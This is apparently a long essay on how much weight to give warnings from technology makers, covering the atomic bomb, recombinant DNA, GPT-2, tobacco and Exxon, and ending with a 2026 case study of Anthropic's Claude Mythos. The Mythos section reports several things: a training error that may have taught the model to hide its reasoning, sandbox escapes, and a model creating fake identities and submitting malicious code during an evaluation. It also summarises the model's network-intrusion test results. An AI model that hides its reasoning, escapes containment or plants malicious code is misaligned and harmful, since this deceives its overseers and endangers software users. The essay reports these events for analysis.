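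When warnings give low probabilities, a run of false alarms is weaker evidence against the people who raised them than it seems. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Suppose he meant exactly 10% and ten years pass without a catastrophe. He would have thought that outcome 90% likely, so a forecaster who had said 1% would score only slightly better. Even if every figure were correct, ten unrelated 10% warnings would all fail to come true about a third of the time, since 0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.35.

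### The atomic scientists and the Soviet bomb

In the autumn of 1945, scientists from the Manhattan Project began a public campaign for international control of atomic energy. Boyer, in *By the bomb's early light*, heads his chapters on them "From Bomb-Makers to Political Sages". They knew that people listened to them because they had built the bomb. When their organisation, the Federation of Atomic Scientists, proposed to admit all scientists, some members objected because they feared that newcomers would dilute their cachet, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2007), as the group was later called.

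The federation's first formal publication was *One World or None* (1946), a one-dollar paperback of essays that sold 100,000 copies. According to Time's *Science* pages, the book had 17 contributors, including five Nobel prizewinners, and was a "hair-raising warning of swiftly approaching disaster".

One essay, "How Close Is the Danger?", contained a forecast definite enough to check. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz considered what another country would need to make a bomb, including a motive, scientific talent, industry and uranium, and concluded that it would take five years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. Gordin compares their forecast with many others from the period in *How Long Until Armageddon?*.

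| Forecaster and date | Forecast of a Soviet bomb | Years implied | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Groves, September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–1955 | 3 to 6 years late |
| Leo Szilard, physicist, October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years | 1951 | 2 years late |
| General Groves, November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | 1960–1965 | 11 to 16 years late |
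| Senator Arthur Vandenberg, December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years | 1947 | 2 years early |
| Bethe and Seitz, 1946 | 5 years | 1951 | 2 years late |
| Arthur Compton, physicist, May 1948 | At least 4 years, and possibly not before 1970 | 1952 or later | 3 years late or more |
| CIA, September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, and mid-1950 at the earliest | 1950–1953 | 1 to 4 years late |

Only Vandenberg, a politician, expected the Soviet bomb too early, and he soon changed his estimate to five years. The alarmed physicists expected it somewhat too late, and so did Oppenheimer. In a letter of April 1948, he wrote that he tended to believe the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". When a lawyer read the letter back to him at his 1954 hearing, he said, "This was a bad guess." Colleagues suspected Oppenheimer of dramatising the bomb, but on this question at least, he had underestimated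 the danger.

Groves knew more of the project's secrets than anyone, and his estimates were among the worst. He doubted that Soviet industry could support so large an effort. War on the Rocks recounts that he began asking the heads of American companies about this in May 1945, and they told him the Soviets lacked the necessary infrastructure. He also knew that an organisation he ran had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium. But he seems not to have allowed for the Soviet spies in his own project, although he knew more about them than most people did.

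Gordin doesn't give the physicists much credit for coming closer. The obstacles Groves had named, such as the uranium shortage and the ruined economy, were the ones that slowed the Soviets most. Nobody had allowed for Stalin's ability to strip factories from Eastern Europe and put the bomb ahead of the needs of a hungry population. Terror could speed up mining and construction but not the physics, so the physicists' estimate turned out to be the most useful, for reasons they hadn't foreseen.

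The experience of the 1940s is a reason to be somewhat cautious about Axios' argument for heeding people who have seen unreleased AI models. Groves knew better than anyone how hard it had been for Americans to build a bomb, but the question was what people would do in another country, where the United States had no agents.

The forecasts also tended to serve the forecasters' interests. According to Gordin, the newly created Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, expected the Soviets to have one soon, while the Navy, which may have feared becoming obsolete, expected a longer wait. Both could find data to support their view. The Air Force was presumably closer to the truth, though its interest was just as obvious as the Navy's. Makers can also boast by reassuring people. Groves's forecast of twenty years may have contained some vanity, since it implied that hardly anyone could repeat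 what he had done, though nothing shows that this influenced him.

"Five years" was the most common answer, but the people who gave it did not all mean the same thing. Gordin points out that "having the bomb" could mean understanding the design, running a reactor, producing the fuel, testing a weapon, building a stockpile or being able to strike the United States. Few forecasters specified which they meant. People who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, so their predicted date had slipped by four years. Government estimates changed less. An account from the CIA quotes an American intelligence report of October 1946 that expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and analysts kept to roughly those dates until the Soviet test proved them wrong.

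The scientists' larger prediction, in the title of their book, was that the world would either unite or destroy itself. Eighty years later it has done neither. Inkstick describes world government as the leading conviction of the atomic scientists and their allies, and judges it further off today than in 1945. The title set no date, so a defender could say the choice is still coming, but so far there has been a third outcome, in which rival governments keep thousands of nuclear weapons and don't use them.

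### The geneticists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to use it to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), his student Janet Mertz mentioned the plan on a summer course in 1971. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, was horrified by the thought of such bacteria getting into people, and told Berg so. Berg was indignant, but he dropped that experiment.

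By 1973 two other Californian scientists, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had made the technique much easier. Researchers began telephoning Berg for materials to do what he called "some kind of horror experiment". He asked whether they had considered the risks and often found that they hadn't.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). Cohen and Boyer signed it, as did James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. The group asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked for an official committee to study the hazards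 and an international meeting early the next year.

The letter warned that bacteria might spread among people and cause untreatable infections or cancer, but it gave no estimate of how likely this was, how many people it might affect or when. The signatories wrote that they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that following their advice would delay or perhaps end some worthwhile research. Berg later told Discover that the group had concluded "we didn't really know if there is any danger".

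Many scientists protested against the pause, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with lawyers and reporters present. Watson wanted the experiments to resume with or without rules. On the last evening several lawyers explained that the scientists could be personally liable for an accident, which, Berg recalled, "put the fear of God into the audience". That night the organisers drew up a plan with four levels of risk and stricter containment at each higher level. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines based on that plan in June 1976.

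The public then became alarmed just as some of the scientists were calming down. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, wondered aloud whether Harvard was about to fulfil "Dr. Frankenstein's dream", and the city imposed its own three-month moratorium. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced sixteen bills to regulate the work. None of the feared accidents happened, and the bills lost support. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in January 1980, and made them voluntary in 1981.

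In 1975 some experts argued that the altered organisms posed no risk at all. Twenty years later, Berg himself co-wrote *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), which reports that by the "overwhelming assessment today" those experts were right. Scientists had done millions of experiments, and high-school students were doing some of them in class, but nobody had documented any harm to public health from the technology.

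That makes the letter a false alarm, but not an exaggeration. Its writers said they didn't know whether the experiments were safe, which was true in 1974.

The signatories disagreed about whether it had been worthwhile. Watson was complaining about the pause before the conference met, and thought himself a "jackass" for having signed. In 1977 he called the whole affair "hopelessly overblown" and compared it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. The same year, Berg told a senator that it had become "nightmarish and disastrous", and told a television interviewer that he didn't know if he would do it again. In February 1978 he drafted a revision of his letter, explaining that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm, but he never published it. Later in life, Berg came to be proud of Asilomar. David Baltimore, another signatory, said that things would have been "a lot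 worse" otherwise. He may have been thinking of politics, since the experiments turned out to be harmless.

The researchers seem to have had little to gain from their warning. Baltimore put aside his polio studies during the pause, and Berg spent years at public hearings when he would rather have been in the laboratory. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) thinks that scientists won the public's trust because the people giving the warning "had every incentive to be left free". They do seem to have been sincere, though they turned out to be wrong about the danger.

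They did gain something later. Congress passed no restrictive law, and the researchers largely wrote the rules they then had to follow. Berg admits that the people at Asilomar had a stake in not leaving the rules to others. The rules held back the scientists who wrote them, though a critic might still call this regulatory capture. Boyer also co-founded Genentech in 1976 to exploit the technique. Its shares doubled when it went public in October 1980, on the day Berg learned he had won a Nobel Prize. But the share gains and the prize came from the usefulness of recombinant DNA, and the alarm had endangered the business by provoking sixteen bills.

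The organisers of Asilomar considered only accidents, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings. The millions of harmless experiments therefore show that laboratory accidents were less dangerous than people feared, but they show very little about what somebody might do with the technique on purpose.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a fairly obscure research laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, and it could write a page or more of coherent prose. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four ways people might misuse such a model: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, filling social media with abusive or faked posts, and producing spam and phishing messages (which trick people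 into giving up passwords or money). OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full model.

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it said it was withholding the model because of its concerns about malicious uses. It described this as an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The announcement doesn't contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", though writers often attribute it to OpenAI and The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* puts it in quotation marks. OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit readers who were excited about such models.

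Many people were unimpressed. Five years later, Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, recalled in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that critics saw the decision as "weird marketing for a trinket", an offence against academic openness, or the work of young people who didn't understand the world.

OpenAI then released the model in stages, with larger versions in May and August and the full one in November. By August, OpenAI reported, other groups had built systems that could train a model of the same size, so withholding it was becoming less useful. In November OpenAI published its own and its partners' findings. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing, the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 of the version already available. MIT Technology Review reported that readers in a Cornell study took GPT-2's articles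 for real news nearly as often as articles from the *New York Times*. Another group had adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time, which the company considered too unreliable to use alone.

So the model could do much of what OpenAI had feared, but after nine months the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It admitted that it couldn't know about every threat.

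The misuse came later, with better models, and differed from what OpenAI had prepared for. In 2020 the company began selling access to GPT-3, the next model in the series, and worried mostly about political disinformation. It limited how much text customers could generate because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand, but it then found that the limits made little difference. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives two examples that had featured less in the company's planning: spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

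Clark says that everything on the 2019 list happened, but "with significantly better AI systems that came out far later", and that the effects had so far been less significant than he and his colleagues expected. He thinks the most disruptive use had been one they hadn't listed, the mass production of poor writing to make money online. They had asked themselves what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the model, assuming that other people would be as capable as they were. But few organisations had OpenAI's skills, and abuse spread only when companies made the technology easy enough for anybody to use. Groves had made the opposite mistake. He knew how hard the work had been for his own side and assumed that his rivals couldn't manage it.

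Clark also thinks that holding the model back encouraged others to build and publish their own versions, partly to prove OpenAI wrong. Delay couldn't have worked for long anyway, because the cost of training GPT-2 fell from about $50,000 in 2019, by one public estimate, to $250 by 2024, by Clark's rough calculation.

His account deserves some scrutiny too. By 2024 he was at Anthropic, and in the same essay he argues against licensing requirements and other strict rules for AI development, a position that might suit an AI company. But he is criticising his own work, and OpenAI's reports from 2019 and 2022 support most of what he says about it. His judgement that the harm was modest dates from June 2024, and AI models have become far more capable since.

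In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus treats the GPT-2 announcement as an early use of a publicity tactic that some of the same people have repeated at Anthropic. Later events don't settle whether he is right about their motives, but they do show that the group was wrong about timing. Clark also concedes that they should have done more experiments before naming some of the dangers. For example, they had tested whether people believed fake news articles, but not whether the model could impersonate anyone. This was mild exaggeration, though the announcement was still more careful than their beliefs. Clark remembers thinking that the misuse was imminent, but they wrote only that they could imagine it.

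### Makers who said there was little to fear

On January 4, 1954, American tobacco companies published a full-page advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". According to *Jan. 4, 1954*, a document in the University of California, San Francisco's archive of industry papers, it ran in more than 400 newspapers and was meant to reach 43 million people. It responded to experiments on mice that had linked smoking to cancer. The companies told smokers that they didn't believe their products were harmful. They also made promises, which PBS has reprinted, to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", put a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" in charge, and appoint an advisory board of scientists with no interest in the industry.

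Ten years later the US Surgeon General's committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and later research extended the finding to women and to many other diseases. The companies had given false reassurance about a product that tens of millions of people were using every day.

The tobacco companies' promise to fund research was poor evidence of what they believed. A research programme cost little compared with what they stood to lose if people stopped smoking, and a company that suspected its cigarettes were deadly had the most reason to want the delay that more research would bring.

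Exxon's case is easier to score because the company's scientists made numerical forecasts. For *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected every internal company document on global warming that they could find in public archives, 32 in all, and 72 scientific papers by company researchers. Twelve of these contained a total of sixteen temperature projections, made between 1977 and 2003, most of them from models that Exxon's own scientists had built or run. The paper compares these projections with the temperatures that followed.

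They made the comparison in two ways. One was simply to check how much the world had warmed by a given date. This is a little unfair to a forecaster who understood the climate but guessed wrongly how much coal and oil people would burn. So they also calculated how much warming each model predicted for a given amount of extra heating by greenhouse gases:

implied warming from doubled carbon dioxide = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in heating)

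Suppose a forecaster expected 2 watts per square metre of extra heating to warm the planet by 1°C by a certain date, but people burned less fuel than he assumed, so heating rose by 1 watt and temperature by 0.5°C. His forecast was double the actual warming. He still understood the danger correctly, because both his forecast and the actual figures imply that doubling carbon dioxide, which adds 3.7 watts per square metre, would cause 1.85°C of warming.

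Between 63% and 83% of the projections proved accurate. On average they predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C, which matched the forecasts of academic and government scientists to within the margin of error. Supran and colleagues also gave the projections a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming that temperatures won't change. The company's projections averaged between 67% and 75%. Its scientists were also right to reject the idea of a coming ice age and to predict that human-caused warming would first be detectable in about 2000, give or take five years.

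In public the company emphasised uncertainty. According to Supran and colleagues, it disparaged climate models, promoted the myth of global cooling that its own scientists had rejected, and claimed not to know whether humans were warming the planet. Two of the three researchers have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies and have supported campaigns to sell oil shares, so they aren't neutral. But readers don't have to rely much on their word, because the documents are public and anybody can compare a forecast from 1982 with the temperatures recorded since.

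Exxon's scientists were makers too, in the sense that they worked for a company whose product caused the harm. They warned executives of "potentially catastrophic" warming as early as 1977, though the company had strong commercial reasons to prefer different news. Their warnings proved much more reliable than what the company later told the public, but a listener in 1980 couldn't have read the internal memos, which journalists uncovered in 2015.

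### What the record is worth

| Speaker | Likely motive besides honest belief | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bethe and Seitz, 1946 | Support for international control | Another country could build a bomb in five years | The Soviet Union tested one in three |
| Contributors to *One World or None*, 1946 | The same, and their own public standing | World government or destruction | Neither, so far |
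| General Groves, November 1945 | Perhaps pride in what he had built | No Soviet bomb for 15 to 20 years | Tested in less than four |
| Berg and colleagues, 1974 | Keeping control of their own rules | Some experiments might spread disease | No documented harm to public health |
| OpenAI, 2019 | Publicity, recruits, influence | People could misuse models like GPT-2 for fake news, abuse and spam | Happened later, with better models and less effect than feared (as of 2024) |
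| Tobacco companies, 1954 | Sales and fear of lawsuits | Cigarettes are not harmful | Smoking causes cancer and other diseases |
| Exxon, in public | Oil sales | The science is too uncertain | Its own scientists' forecasts were mostly accurate |

Counting the rows of this table won't show how often makers are right, since the way these cases turned out helped make them famous. Tobacco and oil companies are the standard examples of corporate denial because they were wrong about something enormous. People seldom write histories of firms that correctly called their products safe. Warnings about harms that never happened are also easy to forget unless, like the one from Berg's group, they stopped research around the world.

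A fairer count would start with all the warnings and reassurances that makers gave in a given field and period, selected without regard to how they turned out. Supran and colleagues did something like this for one company, Exxon, by including every relevant document they could find. But they were limited to documents that had become public, and they chose Exxon partly because so many of its documents were.

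A successful warning can also remove the evidence that it was right. If people take precautions and nothing happens, the danger may have been imaginary or the precautions may have worked. Sometimes we can tell which by looking at what happened after the precautions were relaxed. The NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA, and laboratories went on to do millions of experiments with fewer safeguards. If the original fear had been right, some of those experiments should have hurt people. This argument doesn't cover the few kinds of experiment that are still restricted. There was a smaller test of the same sort when OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, and the feared wave of abuse didn't follow until much better models arrived.

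Supran and colleagues' method of allowing for different amounts of fuel burned can also help in judging warnings that people heeded. If governments had cut emissions sharply in the 1980s, the world would have warmed less than Exxon's scientists predicted, and critics might now be mocking their forecasts. Scientists could still have checked how much warming each unit of heating produced. A warning in the form "if you do this much of X, expect this much of Y" can therefore be checked even after people heed it, unlike a general warning of disaster.

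Neither method works for nuclear war, because we have only one world to observe and nobody wants to remove the precautions to see what happens. Governments may have avoided using the bomb since 1945 because atomic scientists frightened them, because each feared retaliation, or because they were lucky. If their warnings helped, the scientists deserve some credit for the failure of their own prediction. But they may have misjudged the danger, and we can't tell which from eighty years without a nuclear war. Even a yearly risk of 1%, which would be a terrible risk to run, would give the world about a 45% chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long.

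A warning can also be early without being wrong. Clark applies a traders' saying to forecasts of AI's dangers: "the market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent". He believes that people who understand a technology often foresee its misuses correctly but are bad at judging their timing and severity. OpenAI's list from 2019 fits that description. But anyone whose prediction has failed can claim to have been early, and a speaker who never gave a date can go on claiming it indefinitely. It is best to get a date when the speaker gives the warning and to record it as a calendar year, such as "by 1951", because a phrase like "within five years", which was still in use in 1949, moves the deadline each time someone repeats it.

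## A complete example: Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, an AI model that it would not sell to the public because the model was so good at breaking into software. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in much the same way seven years earlier. This time outsiders tested the model within weeks, and by December there was a fair amount of evidence about what followed.

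### What Anthropic said

The public first learned of Claude Mythos Preview in March, when a misconfigured website exposed a draft blog post in which Anthropic called the model "a step change", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic had written the draft for publication, so it isn't evidence of what the company believed in private.

Anthropic's official announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), followed on April 7. It states that AI models can now outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such skills to spread soon and said that the effects on economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Under the arrangement, also called Project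 Glasswing, eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than forty other organisations would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software.

Anthropic wrote in its announcement, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available," and added that it eventually wanted customers to use models of this class at scale, once it had better safeguards. Two days later Wiblin (2026), in *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a recording for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said that Anthropic had decided the model was "too dangerous to release to the public". The phrase "too dangerous to release" doesn't appear in the announcement. It is a reasonable paraphrase of the first half of Anthropic's sentence, but it leaves out the second half, so the public release in June looks more like a change of mind than it was.

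Other people made much stronger claims. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that if the tool became widely available, "every criminal actor, terrorist organization and country" would be able to hack any major infrastructure system. Wiblin said that the model could break into "almost any computer on Earth". Anthropic claimed neither in its announcement. The company was fairly definite about what the model could do but vague about the harm, and it didn't estimate how many attacks to expect or when.

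### What the company stood to gain

Anthropic got publicity. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security researcher, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. The company was also preparing to sell shares, and had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing just over a week before the June release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

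The partners were also potential customers. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) they put in and $125 per million they got out. The company also wanted influence. It said in the announcement that it was discussing the model with American officials, and argued that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI, a policy that would suit an American AI company.

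Anthropic could have given the model to the same partners quietly and left outside testers to publish the results. It chose to make a large announcement instead, which suggests it wanted attention. But attention also served its stated purpose, because it wanted everyone who runs software to install security updates faster.

The influence did not work out as a critic might have predicted. On June 12, three days after releasing two new models of the same class, Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend access to both. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Whatever part Anthropic's own warnings played, a company that calls its product's abilities a matter of national security can expect that a government might agree.

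### What it gave up

Wiblin thought holding the model back was a serious sacrifice. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months, which he attributed to the usefulness of its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. He read the test scores as showing that Mythos had advanced about twice as far as past trends predicted. He argued that if usefulness kept pace with the scores, a general release would probably push revenue "into the hundreds of billions".

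*Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, objects that Wiblin gives no source for this figure and says the figure reads like "pure marketing for potential investors". The essay adds that AI companies heavily subsidise their customers, so revenue is a poor measure of what the models are worth. It also suggests that Mythos may not have been ready for release, in which case Anthropic gave up nothing by holding it back and was building excitement before its listing.

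Wiblin's figure is an annual rate, and the public got a version of the model after nine weeks. If Mythos would have raised revenue overnight from $30 billion a year to $200 billion, the delay cost Anthropic about $29 billion in revenue. If it would have added only $10 billion a year, the delay cost about $1.7 billion. Nobody outside the company knew in April that the wait would be so short, but Anthropic may have known roughly how long it would be.

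The model did work. While testing it, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. But the model may still have been awkward to sell. Anthropic priced the April preview at two and a half times what it charged for the public version in June, so the preview may have been expensive to run. Anthropic also said the model lacked adequate safeguards, and in that sense the company and its critic agreed that it wasn't ready.

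There is a further problem with treating the lost revenue as proof of honesty. The revenue would have been enormous only if Mythos was as good as Anthropic said. A company bluffing about an ordinary model would have lost much less by holding it back. A costly signal should be cheaper for someone telling the truth, and here, at least as far as sales are concerned, it was cheaper for a bluffer. (An honest company would also have avoided the lawsuits and accidents that might follow the release of a dangerous model, which makes up for some of this.)

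Anthropic took a clearer risk by letting other people use the model. Google and Microsoft also build AI, and either could have told reporters that Mythos was nothing special. Companies don't usually advertise by admitting mistakes, but a commenter on the EA Forum essay pointed out that Anthropic had disclosed some that outsiders would have struggled to discover. For example, in about 8% of one stage of training, a technical error had given the software that scored the model access to the model's private reasoning, which may have taught the model to hide what it was thinking.

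### What outsiders found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the most direct tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the shorter ones, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could do the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. In a longer test, it had to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. In May a newer version finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three, according to an AISI post quoted in Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance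 rapidly in new AISI tests*.

These simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against good defences. This supports what Anthropic said, but not what Friedman said.

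Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the scores came from the AI companies, so the index isn't fully independent of them.

Epoch AI also distinguishes finding a flaw from turning it into a working attack, two skills that the public argument often confused. It judged Mythos Preview a large advance in building attacks, which Anthropic's researchers said had worried them most. The evidence on finding flaws was unclear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Glasswing had also funded much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of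 curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, received five reports from Mythos, only one of which identified a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Their lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos found problems better than earlier tools.

The sceptics' favourite evidence was also about finding flaws. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, reports that the security expert Stanislav Fort showed eight small, cheap models a flaw that Anthropic had advertised, and all eight detected it. Newport also cites the head of the AI company Hugging Face, who said that small models had recovered much of Mythos's analysis. But a reader commented under the article that both reports came from a single experiment by Fort's company, AISLE. The reader quoted AISLE's own caveat that it had given the models the faulty code directly, often with hints, so their results were "an upper bound"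 on what they could do alone. Finding the faulty code in a whole program is harder than spotting the flaw once someone has isolated that code. AISLE had already argued that well-designed software can do much of this narrowing down, as it does in Anthropic's system, but AISLE didn't demonstrate that step in this experiment.

Newport compares scores on a security test, where Mythos got 83.1% and Opus 4.6 got 66.6%, and calls the gain solid but incremental. One could also say that the failure rate halved. Wiblin gave his listeners a comparison that favoured Mythos more, saying it could turn a Firefox bug into a serious attack 72% of the time and Opus 4.6 could do so 1% of the time. The EA Forum essay explains that Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences for this test, and that nearly all the successes relied on two bugs that Mozilla had already fixed. Without those two, Mythos fully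 succeeded 4.4% of the time.

### How many of the flaws were real

By May 22 Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in free software and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as Mythos had rated them. The 90.6% is somewhat generous, because Anthropic counts a finding as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers decided not to fix it. At the 62.4% rate, the 6,202 would still include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. So Mythos overrated many of the flaws it found, but the claim of "thousands" was probably right.

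By then, developers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the company's claims with its public ledger nearly five months into the project. Anthropic said it had 26,153 findings, but only 2,736 were in the ledger, with 202 of those marked as fixed. The company's dashboard put the number fixed at 421. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

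Garrity works for a company that sells data about vulnerabilities, but his figures come from Anthropic's records. He doubts the company's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings are real, partly because the ledger contains more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. That is weak evidence, because the 245 withdrawals are about 9% of the ledger, which isn't obviously inconsistent with the claim, and the number of fixes depends mainly on how fast people work. Schneier also found it "weird" that almost nothing had been patched, and complained that Anthropic kept the details secret. Secrecy makes the claims harder to check, but security researchers usually keep flaws secret until a fix is available. The shortage of fixes is a poor reason to think the danger is small, because attackers can use a real flaw until someone fixes it.

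### How far to believe it

Suppose that before April 7 a listener saw a 30% chance that Anthropic's next model would be a large advance in attacking software. Suppose also that if it was, there was an 80% chance that Anthropic would announce this and hold the model back. The chance of the same announcement about an ordinary model depends on the company's motive. It might be 10% if Anthropic had little to gain from alarm, 40% if it had a moderate amount to gain, and 80% if it would have made the announcement whatever the model could do.

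Suppose also that outside results as strong as AISI's and Epoch AI's had a 0.8 chance of occurring if the advance was real and a 0.1 chance if it wasn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. The two results are treated as one piece of evidence because Epoch AI's index includes AISI's scores.

Friedman's claim that the model would let any criminal hack any major infrastructure needs a separate calculation. The listener might initially give it a 10% probability. Tests on undefended networks are only weak evidence for it, so their ratio might be 1.5. All these probabilities are illustrative, and for simplicity the announcement has the same ratios for both claims.

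| Chance of the announcement if the claim is false | Large advance: after announcement | Large advance: after tests | Hack any infrastructure: after announcement | Hack any infrastructure: after tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (little to gain from alarm) | 77% | 96% | 47% | 57% |
| 0.4 (moderate gain) | 46% | 87% | 18% | 25% |
| 0.8 (would warn regardless) | 30% | 77% | 10% | 14% |

Based on the announcement alone, the estimate of a large advance ranges from 30% to 77%, depending on the assumed motive. Wiblin and his critic were in effect arguing about which row to use. The top row is about right if Anthropic made a sacrifice that a bluffer would have refused, and the bottom row is closer if the model wasn't ready to sell.

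After the tests, the choice of row matters much less. A listener who gave the company's word no weight but read the test results would reach 77%, the same as a listener who trusted the company and read nothing else. The starting estimate now matters more than the motive. In the middle row, someone who began at 10% instead of 30% would end at 64%, and someone who began at 50% would end at 94%.

The tests hardly addressed Friedman's claim, so the motive still matters a great deal in judging it. The estimate runs from 14% to 57% depending on how much the listener trusts Anthropic, even though Anthropic hadn't made the claim.

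### What happened by December

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that in under three months the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. Anthropic said it now had more confidence in its safeguards. Fable 5's filters block dangerous requests about subjects such as hacking and biology, and usually pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic kept improving the restricted version and released Mythos 5.2 in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, describes it as better at finding flaws and less likely to break out of test environments.

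Anthropic was right that others would soon have similar skills. In February, AISI had estimated that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks was doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that pace. GPT-5.5 also gave sceptics a good argument, because OpenAI had launched it without causing a catastrophe. But government agencies with no financial interest in the models were worried too. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'Act now'* that in June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away.

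Anthropic also reported real attacks. In September it said that attackers had used Claude to break into several victims' systems and steal data, with the AI doing much of the work itself, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026). In July, with no criminal involved, Mythos 5 created fake identities during an AISI evaluation and submitted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe. In its April announcement, the company had warned mainly about people misusing such models.

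Then, over six days in November, Microsoft's email failed, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States, several banks had trouble, and the National Security Agency's classified network went down. The companies and agencies all said that nobody had hacked them, although the failures looked like the attack Friedman had feared. They said that in most cases an upgrade or repair had gone wrong (Parekh, 2026, *AI: ‘Vulnageddon’ Arrives, and It’s Here to Stay a While*).

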